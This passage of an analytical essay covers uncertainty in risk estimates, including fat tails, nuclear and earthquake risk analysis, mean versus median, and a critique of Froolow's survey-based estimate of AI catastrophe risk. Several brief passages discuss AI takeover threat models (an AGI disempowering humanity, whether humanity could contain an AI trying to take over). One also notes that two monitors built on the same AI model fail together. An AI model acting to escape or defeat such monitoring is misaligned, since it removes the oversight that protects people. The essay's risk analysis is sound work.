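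Far out in the tail, though, exceedance probabilities are only as good as the assumed shape. Weitzman fits a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two facts, a 50% chance that climate sensitivity is above 3°C and a 15% chance that it is above 4.5°C:

| Climate sensitivity above | Normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

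The Pareto and normal curves differ by a factor of 3 at 6°C and by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, so a forecaster should show the tail under more than one plausible shape. If the two shapes seem equally likely, the combined chance of more than 10°C is 0.7%, half the Pareto figure, and the exact normal figure hardly matters. Someone unsure whether a tail is fat should therefore plan for a probability proportionally much closer to the fat-tailed one.

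## Nuclear and earthquake risk analysis: shared parameters and the choice between mean and median

Nuclear engineers have very few core meltdowns to count, whereas climate economists can check their models against a temperature record. The engineers instead calculate how often a meltdown should happen from the failure rates of valves, pumps and generators, a practice called probabilistic risk analysis. They have had to decide how to sample an uncertain number that enters a calculation more than once, and whether to judge the result by its mean or its median. Both questions also arise for takeoff models.

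### From failing parts to an accident frequency

The analyst begins with events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, and works out which further failures would let each one damage the reactor core. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the damage. The frequency of core damage is roughly the sum, over all the cut sets, of

f × p₁ × p₂ × …

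where f is how often the starting event happens and each p is the probability that one safety component fails when the plant needs it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. This cut set then adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million per year.

Nobody knows the failure rates exactly, so Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separate chance from lack of knowledge. They use "frequency" for how often something would happen in a long series of trials, and "probability" for how confident someone is, given what they know. An analyst who is unsure of a failure rate puts a probability distribution over a frequency.

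They illustrate this with a coin. One can ask for the chance of heads on the next toss, or for the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. The answer to the second question is a distribution, and its mean answers the first. The mean is not enough for two tosses, though. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both are equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, but the chance of two heads in a row is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, or 34%. Squaring the mean gives only 25%, because it ignores that a first head makes it more likely that the coin favours heads.

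Kaplan and Garrick also reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it treats a frequent small accident and a rare catastrophe as equal. They prefer a curve that shows how often damage exceeds each level, with further curves to show the analyst's confidence. They add an "other" category for accidents nobody has thought of, and estimate its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. A longer record makes this evidence stronger. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, T years without an event give an expected rate of 1/T per year. That is one in 10,000 after 10,000 reactor-years, and one in five after five years with a new technology.

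### Two valves with one unknown failure rate

The bent coin example illustrates an error that George Apostolakis and Stanley Kaplan described in 1981 in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. A system with two identical valves, either of which can do the job alone, fails only if both stay shut. The analyst estimates the valves' failure probability from one pool of data on valves of that type, so there is only one unknown number, X. Each simulated run must draw X once and use it for both valves, which gives a system failure probability of X². The error is to draw a separate value for each valve, as if their failure probabilities were unrelated.

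Suppose X has a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.01. The standard deviation of its logarithm, s, is then ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The probability that both valves fail, in parts per million, is:

| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each valve | 1 | 7.1 | 26 |
| One shared draw | 1 | 50 | 100 |

If X has median m, the mean of the product is m²exp(s²) for two separate draws and m²exp(2s²) for a shared one. The mean for separate draws is exp(s²) times the squared median, and the mean for a shared draw is larger by the same factor again, which is 7.1 here.

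A best-guess run with X at its median gives 1 in a million. With X at its mean of 0.0027, it gives 7.1 in a million, which would be exactly right if the two valves were separate unknowns. The rest of the gap comes from Jensen's inequality applied to X² and equals the variance of X. The median is 1 in a million in both rows, so an analyst who reports only medians won't notice the mistake.

Redundancy reduces risk much less when the parts share an uncertain failure probability. If the first valve fails, the probability that the second fails too is 1.9%, not 0.27%, because the first failure is evidence that valves of this type are bad. Adding a third identical valve cuts the risk only about ninefold, though it would appear to cut it 375-fold if the analyst drew a separate failure probability for each valve.

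The error is smaller when the parameter is less uncertain. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) reworks the two-valve case with Apostolakis and Kaplan's own figures, which have a narrower spread. The mean is 6.0 in a million with a shared draw and 2.3 in a million with separate draws, a factor of 2.7. The standard deviations differ by a factor of about seven.

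A plant model has so many cut sets that analysts discard those with frequencies below some cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues warn that if analysts calculate these frequencies with separate draws, they may discard combinations that belong in the model, and a correct simulation afterwards cannot restore them.

Even a correct simulation needs many draws, because about half of the mean of 50 comes from the 1 in 400 draws where X is above 5%. With 10,000 random draws, the standard error is more than a quarter of the mean, and reducing it to 5% of the mean takes more than 300,000 draws. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to keep adding draws until the standard error is small or stops changing. They recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally likely slices and samples every slice, because it needs far fewer draws.

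A shared failure rate is different from a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a bad batch of lubricant, disables several parts together. Valves with a shared rate can fail independently once the rate is fixed, and are linked only through what the analyst knows about that rate. A model needs to include both kinds of dependence. Earthquakes add a third, because they shake every part at once. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), many specialists have long believed that the method for handling earthquake dependence could be better, but they disagree on how.

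### The same rule in a takeoff model

Under the shared-draw rule, every place in a model that uses the same unknown gets the same sampled value. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require the modeller to judge how strongly two parameters move together, as the correlations imposed by Davidson and the AI Futures modellers do. It is also stricter than a shared denominator, like the one in Tadepalli's two ratios, which links two results only loosely.

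In a takeoff model, uncertain parameters are often shared across years instead of places. The returns to research, for example, should be drawn once for the whole run, unless the modeller has a reason to think they change. If a simulation redraws them every month, high and low values cancel out and most of the uncertainty disappears.

In the earlier growth example, the economy grew at either 1% or 3% a year for 85 years, ending up either 2.3 or 12.3 times as large, with a mean of 7.3. If each run instead redraws the rate every year, the mean is 5.4, the same as in a best-guess run at 2%, and nine runs in ten fall between 4.6 and 6.2. The second simulation therefore gives little more than the best-guess result with narrow error bars, although it looks like a full treatment of uncertainty.

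### What US nuclear rules ask for

The NRC publishes numerical limits in its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). When a company wants to change a licensed plant, the NRC looks at how much the change would add to the frequency of core damage:

| Increase, per million reactor-years | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | The NRC considers the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
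| 1 to 10 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. The NRC deliberately keeps the boundaries inexact, and it also considers safety margins and backup protections that are not included in the numbers.

The figure to compare with these limits is the mean of the distribution from propagating the uncertain inputs. The analyst must give the same sampled value to all components whose failure rates come from the same parameter, unless they can show that this makes no difference to the decision. Using a shared value can easily change the decision. Suppose a change to the plant adds a cut set in which a starting event happens once in ten years and both valves from the example then fail. The cut set's frequency per million years is 0.1 in a run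 at the median, 0.7 with separate draws and 5 with a shared draw. Only at the last figure would the company have to show that the plant's total risk is acceptable.

One reason to use the mean is that the NRC's safety goals refer to mean values. Another is that the means for different hazards add up to the mean of the total, which is not true of medians. Drouin and colleagues also point out that the mean responds to the spread of a distribution, while the median is just its middle value. In typical plant studies the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. If the distribution is log-normal, the mean is then 1.7 to 4 times the median, so a company that compared medians with the limits would understate its plant's risk by that factor.

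The mean deals only with uncertainty that the analyst has put into the model. For the rest, the rules distinguish three kinds:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as failure rates. Analysts propagate it.
- Model uncertainty concerns the equations and assumptions, like the structural uncertainty in takeoff models. Analysts sometimes give weights to rival models, but more often they rerun the analysis with a reasonable alternative and check whether the decision changes.
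- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Analysts can extend the study, estimate an upper bound for the missing part, or leave more room below the limit.

An alternative assumption counts as reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This test keeps the number of reruns manageable in a mature field. Takeoff modellers would find it harder to use because they disagree, for example, about whether research labour can replace scarce computing power, and neither answer is broadly accepted.

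### A plant on both sides of the limit

The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents, NUREG-1150, shows how much the choice of mean or median can matter. Its estimates of core damage at the Surry plant in Virginia are given below, per million reactor-years. There are two sets of earthquake figures because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had each studied the likely shaking.

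| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore hazard | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI hazard | 6 | 25 | 100 |

For failures inside the plant, the mean is 1.7 times the median. For earthquakes with the Livermore figures, it is eight times the median.

Leaving out fires, the mean total is 160 with the Livermore figures and 65 with EPRI's, on either side of today's guideline of 100. If both distributions are log-normal and independent, the median total is about 50 even with the Livermore figures, half the guideline. (Adding the two medians would give 38, which is too low.) So an analyst who used medians would have found the plant acceptable with either study, while one who used means would have had to decide which study to believe.

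The same thing happened at other sites. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports Allin Cornell's 1992 finding that the two studies had broadly similar medians, but that Livermore's wider uncertainty made its means much higher.

A simple formula shows how this comes about. A seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site exceeds each strength, a. Suppose that frequency falls as a^(−k), and that the analyst's predictions of shaking have a log-normal error with standard deviation σ. An error in the shaking then becomes an error in the frequency raised to the power k, and

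mean frequency = median frequency × exp(½k²σ²)

With k = 3, the mean is 1.2 times the median when σ is 0.2, and 3.1 times the median when σ is 0.5. Two teams can therefore agree about the most likely shaking and still give a regulator very different mean estimates, only because one team is more uncertain.

### The dispute of 2005

Experts have disagreed about whether the less confident team's answer should lead to a stronger building. In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in *Earthquake Spectra* that, rather than designers using the mean, decision-makers should choose a percentile of the hazard according to how confident they wished to be. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean in a reply.

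Abrahamson and Bommer worried that a few extreme models can control the mean, especially for very rare shaking. Suppose 19 experts put the frequency of some level of shaking at 1 in a million per year, and a twentieth puts it at 100 in a million. The median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 6 in a million, with the twentieth expert accounting for 84% of the mean. Abrahamson and Bommer also doubted that the weights analysts give to rival models can be treated as real probabilities, since they are judgements of merit. If an analyst could as easily have given an extreme model a weight of 2% as 5%, the mean is arbitrary to a similar degree.

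The best argument on the other side is that percentiles are arbitrary too, though less obviously. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of guidelines for earthquake studies that predates the dispute, explains why. Suppose all we know about damaging earthquakes near a site is that one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking in a given year. One analyst treats them as random events with that known frequency, so the median frequency is 1 in 10,000. Another models a hidden fault that has a 10% chance of lying under the site, where it would cause damage once in 1,000 years, and otherwise causes none. The mean is still 1 in 10,000, but the median is zero. The analysts know equally little about next year and differ only in how much of their ignorance they treat as chance.

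That objection seems to rule out using the median of a frequency or probability. It applies to takeoff models whenever the question has a yes-or-no answer. In Li and colleagues' distribution, the mean chance of an explosion is 74%, but the median chance is 100%, because most draws make an explosion certain.

A median date is safer because a takeoff simulation pools all its sources of uncertainty into one distribution of dates, so moving some uncertainty from "chance" to "lack of knowledge" doesn't change the median. But Abrahamson and Bommer's worry about extreme models applies in full to a mean date.

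The National Academies review also makes an exception to its case for the mean. If the estimated hazard will stay the same over a building's lifetime, only today's mean matters. If new evidence could change the estimate, the designer should allow for that, because a higher estimate later may force an expensive reconstruction, while a lower one saves little. Suppose extra strength costs $20 million to add now and $100 million to add later. The designer should add it now if there is a 30% chance that the estimate will rise above the legal limit, but wait if the chance is 5%. Takeoff forecasts can clearly change, since they have moved by years within a single year.

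The review suggests reporting each expert's mean separately to show how far the estimate might move. These means are a rough substitute for the means that future evidence might produce, because that evidence may not prove any of today's experts right. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it publishes Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts side by side.

A best-guess run is sometimes adequate in this field. The National Academies review says that best estimates often give a hazard close to the mean from a large set of alternative models. That agrees with the formula above when σ is small, but it doesn't match the Livermore results. So a single run is a fair shortcut for a well-understood site, but an analyst has to estimate the uncertainty to know whether a site is well understood.

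Teams still differ in how much uncertainty they include. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 studies of individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. Studies that followed the industry's guidelines for consulting experts typically included about as much uncertainty as those that did not, but they varied less. Uncertainty was generally larger in geologically quiet regions, which have fewer earthquakes to learn from. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas offer their results as a benchmark for whether a new study's range is plausible, but warn that analysts might copy earlier ranges. Takeoff modellers have no comparable set of studies, so readers can hardly tell whether a model's range is too wide or too narrow.

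### Probabilistic risk analysis for AI

In 2025, two groups proposed applying these engineering methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, guides an assessor through an AI system's capabilities and other features, traces how each could lead to harm, and asks for a written record of the evidence and assumptions. This addresses completeness well. The assessor places each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, which are easier to defend than exact numbers when data are scarce but do not give a mean that a regulator could compare with a limit.

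The organisation SaferAI stays closer to nuclear practice in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues. The method breaks a scenario into measurable parameters and estimates their values first for a scenario without AI and then for one with AI's help. It combines them into statements such as the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum, which is a point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. In a companion study of cyberattacks, experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm they do, and a Monte Carlo simulation propagates the uncertainty.

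Such a simulation still has to follow the shared-draw rule, and breaking that rule would matter for attacks by AI. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system's chance of completing each one is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%. If the chance for each step varies independently, the attack has a 3% probability of success. If one unknown, the system's general skill, sets the chance for all five steps, the probability is 11%. Likewise, two monitors built on the same AI model are like two valves of the same type, and a company that multiplies their miss rates will overestimate its protection.

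The nuclear rules also rely on decades of records on how often parts fail. New reactor designs have no operating history, so Drouin and colleagues expect wider uncertainty for them and allow analysts to borrow data from other industries, using expert judgement to adjust for the differences. The problem is worse for AI systems because they change with every new version, and their failure data may be out of date before anyone has collected enough.

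Such calculations leave out some of the risk. The NRC concedes that analysts cannot yet assess how an organisation's performance affects the risk at its plant. For AI, that omission is probably more serious than an imprecise failure rate, because a company's decisions about testing, security and release largely determine the danger.

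## "Dissolving" AI risk: when the result depends on how the distribution is summarised

Earthquake engineers disagreed over whether to judge a hazard by its mean or its median, and a similar choice explains most of a result about AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist who writes as Froolow estimated that out-of-control AI has a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if someone invents AGI. Multiplying the central values from his survey gave 18.7%. He attributed the difference to uncertainty that other forecasters had ignored, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The essay won $25,000 in a contest for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

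### A chain of six steps

Froolow took his model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the path to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. Froolow adapted the questions and put them to readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

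| Step, given the ones before it | All answers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
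| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 5,000 draws. Each draw uses a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step, so a single draw can combine the views of six people. The risk was below 3% in about half of the draws and at least 50% in about one in twenty.

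Froolow points out that low and high values do not cancel out in a chain of probabilities. If four of six steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the risk is at most 1.3%. Even a certain sixth step cannot make up for the low one, because no probability can exceed 100%. This explains why so many draws are low, but it does not show that the average risk is low.

### The argument about aliens

The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it should contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. The Drake equation is the usual way to calculate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilisation.

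Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem using nine invented factors whose product is the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A best-guess run sets all nine to 0.1, which gives one civilisation per billion stars. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is 3.7 × 10^−44. When they sampled the factors instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

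The sampling left the mean of N at 100, because the factors are independent, but it lowered the median to about 9 and made values far below 1 fairly common. The chance of an empty galaxy is roughly e^(−N), which is practically zero when N is 100 and 99% when N is 0.01. Because this function is steeply curved, averaging it over the sampled values of N gives a much higher chance of an empty galaxy than evaluating it at the mean, as Jensen's inequality implies.

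With distributions based on current science, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The 38% figure depends heavily on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, because Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic recalculated the model using a range from published estimates for that factor, as for the other factors. The chance of being alone in the galaxy stayed at about half, but the chance for the observable universe fell to almost zero.

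Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) makes the same point with a coin, in a passage that Froolow quotes. If God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the mean is 5 billion, but finding no aliens would not be surprising because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

The coin example works differently for AI risk because humanity can lose control of its future only once, so the mean number of such catastrophes equals the chance of one. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, as one of Froolow's readers put it, the risk is 18%. Civilisations can number in the billions, so a few scenarios with very many of them can raise the mean without making life likely.

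### What sampling does to a product

The mean of a product of independent steps is the product of their means, as in the invented three-factor example earlier, so propagating uncertainty cannot lower the mean risk. It does show that most results lie below that mean.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.81. The mean for each step is 0.41, so a best-guess run gives 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.168. Sampling the two probabilities independently gives 0.0001 in a quarter of the draws, 0.0081 in half of them and 0.6561 in the last quarter. The mean of these results is also 0.168, but the median is 0.0081.

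The geometric mean is also 0.0081. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. It gives a fall from 1% to 0.01% the same weight as a rise from 1% to 100%.

Froolow used a variant, the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% becomes 4. He averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. In the two-step example, this method gives 1.05%, about a sixteenth of the mean.

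### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Froolow published further calculations when readers asked for them. Together they show where his reduction comes from:

| How to combine the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Draw each step from a random person, multiply, then take the mean | 9.65% |
| Draw each step from a random person, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

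The first fall, from 18.7% to 9.74%, happens before any sampling and comes from switching to ordinary means. The survey table averages answers using the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to near-certain answers. For answers of 50% and 99%, the geometric mean of odds is 91%, while the ordinary mean is 74.5%. Most of the survey answers were above 50%, so the switch lowers the product.

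Sampling then leaves the result almost unchanged, at 9.65%, as expected from the rule for independent factors. The small difference comes from missing answers and chance. The fall to 1.6% comes entirely from summarising the same draws with a different average. The calculation uses the geometric mean of odds at both the start and the end, which raises the starting figure and lowers the final one.

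The 1.6% result is also sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would have made it zero, so Froolow changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Oddly, this meant that a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. When Froolow followed a reader's suggestion and left out the most extreme answers to each question, the result rose to about 7%.

### Which average a decision-maker needs

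Another reader, who worked for the foundation behind an earlier version of the contest, argued that the mean is the right guide to action. Suppose a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with both equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance, which implies an average loss of about $11, so someone who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet.

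The same reader accepted that geometric means can be a good way to pool different people's forecasts. Supporters cite two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds predicted better than the mean or the median. He suggested pooling people's estimates of each parameter this way, then propagating any remaining uncertainty and acting on the mean of the outputs. If no uncertainty remains after pooling, this procedure gives 18.7% for Froolow's survey. The same pooling method gives 1.6% if it is applied after multiplying the parameters instead of before.

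Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that any single figure was a poor substitute for the whole distribution. This is a fair defence of the essay's broader message, but not of its headline. For someone deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, the relevant number from his simulation is about 10%.

### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

Froolow's preferred summary is that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He argues that governments and funders should find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, because the two call for different strategies.

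He explained this to a reader with an example. A buyer hears that homes in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells him that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. For the overall risk to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. The buyer's house is therefore probably safe, and he can save a lot of money by finding out who wired it.

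Until the buyer finds out which kind of house he has, he still faces a 10% risk, and an insurer who charged for the median risk of 1% would go bankrupt. Dividing the houses into safe and dangerous ones is useful only because the buyer can find out which he has.

The share of low-risk worlds also depends on how one divides the uncertainty. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance of 99.1%. The National Academies review raised the same objection to using the median frequency of an earthquake. With perfect foresight, the probability of any future event is either 0 or 1, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% should think there is a 60% chance that we live in a world where it is zero. A finding that the risk is "probably below 3%" is therefore compatible with a very serious risk overall.

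The division is useful only if we can say what separates the worlds and whether anyone can learn it or change it. Froolow compared the low-risk and high-risk draws and concluded that, apart from whether people would deliberately misuse AI, the most informative question was whether humanity could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Experts and others also disagreed most on this question. But his draws divide the worlds by which respondents' answers they contain, and no experiment can show which respondent's answers match the real world.

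### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

The survey asked for a single probability at each step. Froolow then treated the spread of the answers as uncertainty about the true value, but the two can be very different. One respondent may be certain that survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another may think that alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would answer 50%, although the first has no doubt about the probability and the second has a great deal. Disagreement between climate models' central results was a similarly poor measure of the uncertainty about warming.

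Mixing answers from different people also loses the correlation between each person's answers. A reader imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and one who gives each 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, so the mean is 47%. If a simulation instead draws each step's probability from either forecaster at random, the mean probability per step is 54.5% and the mean overall risk is only 2.6%, because most draws combine the two forecasters' answers into a set that neither believes.

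Froolow called correlation between the steps the biggest limitation of his essay. He checked the survey and found only modest correlations, mostly around the question of whether alignment is hard. He also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, which keeps the links:

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random person | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

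He was unsure whether the gap between 1.6% and 2.3% was negligible or large enough to invalidate the method, but his instinct was that an estimate with such wide uncertainty could tolerate it. But the geometric mean is a bad test of whether correlation matters. In the two-step example, the mean risk is 16.8% if the steps are independent, 32.8% if both are always high or low together, and 0.81% if one is always high when the other is low. The geometric mean is 0.81% in all three cases, because the average of a sum of logarithms does not depend on how the terms vary together. The geometric mean of odds does change with correlation, but only weakly. The survey's mean risk, by contrast, nearly doubles when each person's answers are kept together.

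Whether to keep the links between a respondent's answers depends on their cause. If some respondents are just pessimistic by temperament, mixing their answers with other people's removes a bias. But if they share a belief about the world, such as that AI will become extremely powerful, that belief should affect several steps together, and mixing the answers discards this joint effect.

Many respondents seem to have implied a far lower risk in their step-by-step answers than they stated directly. The geometric mean of odds is 23.2% for the direct answers but 2.3% for the products of each person's own step-by-step answers, though missing answers might explain some of this gap. Froolow considered the survey consistent because the direct estimate of 23.2% was close to a product of 18.7%, but that product is based on a different kind of average.

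### Six steps to disaster or six steps to safety

Several readers objected that if a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, the model produces a low risk even under complete ignorance about each one. When one reader drew all six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, the mean risk was about 1.6%, because each probability averages 50% and 0.5^6 is 0.016. The match with Froolow's headline figure is a coincidence, but the result shows how much a long chain of steps lowers the estimate by itself.

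The chain could instead consist of steps needed for safety. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe is the default and that many things must go right to prevent it. If safety needs six successes and each has a random probability between 10% and 90%, the mean risk is 98.4%. Both models use the same distributions, so sampling from them cannot show which model is right.

Froolow agreed that his essay took the structure as given, and he limited his conclusions to the one kind of catastrophe he had modelled. He also said that Carlsmith's was the only model with published numbers he could find, and that people who prefer another structure should publish theirs. He had tested a shorter chain of four steps, which made extremely low risks less common but barely changed the geometric mean. This test does not answer the objection, because the shorter chain still assumes that every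 step must go wrong.

### When alignment can come first

In a second contest essay, Froolow addressed structural uncertainty himself. Carlsmith's chain doesn't specify when events happen. It treats alignment as either hard or easy, and leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard but researchers solve it before a catastrophe. Froolow turned the chain into a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic, in which the first to happen prevents the others.

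He fixed the probability of each step at its mean and drew the dates from his survey. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The starting figure was now 9.8% rather than 1.6% because multiplying the mean probabilities gives the mean risk. Some of the reduction comes from runs in which another disaster happens first, so not all of it is good news.

Changing the model's structure so that the order of events mattered would have made no difference in a best-guess run. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. With both at their medians, the catastrophe always comes three to six years before alignment is solved. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved strictly first, and the lower risk appears only when the simulation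 includes their dates.

Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in this model, because researchers have longer to work on alignment. Froolow does not claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's in general. His model assumes that time limits alignment research, although money or expertise might matter more, and that a solution arrives all at once. He expected that specialists could find other structural assumptions with effects at least twice as large.

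### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments need reasons they can explain to the people a policy burdens, and that no existing estimate provides such reasons.

A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, for example, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. But nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before, and nobody has a comparable theory of how societies will develop and control AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts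 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

Track records cannot settle who is right, because someone who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

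Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Scoring rules could raise the estimates further. Forecasters who are unsure of a probability get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a true belief. For the chance of a single event, that intuition has the same weakness as Froolow's headline, because the median depends on how the forecaster divides up the uncertainty.

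Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism resembles Pindyck's complaint that climate models make guesses look more precise than they are, and it applies to Froolow's survey as much as to the estimates he wanted to correct. The 42 respondents had no special evidence, and improving the arithmetic does not add any. But the lack of evidence does not make the risk small. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and that doing so would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that this is also a forecast, and that uncertainty weakens it too.

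Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked that such policies also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Some measures may meet both conditions. But a government considering a costly safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk is high still has to judge how likely that is, and the answer from Froolow's own survey differs sixfold between the mean and the average he preferred.
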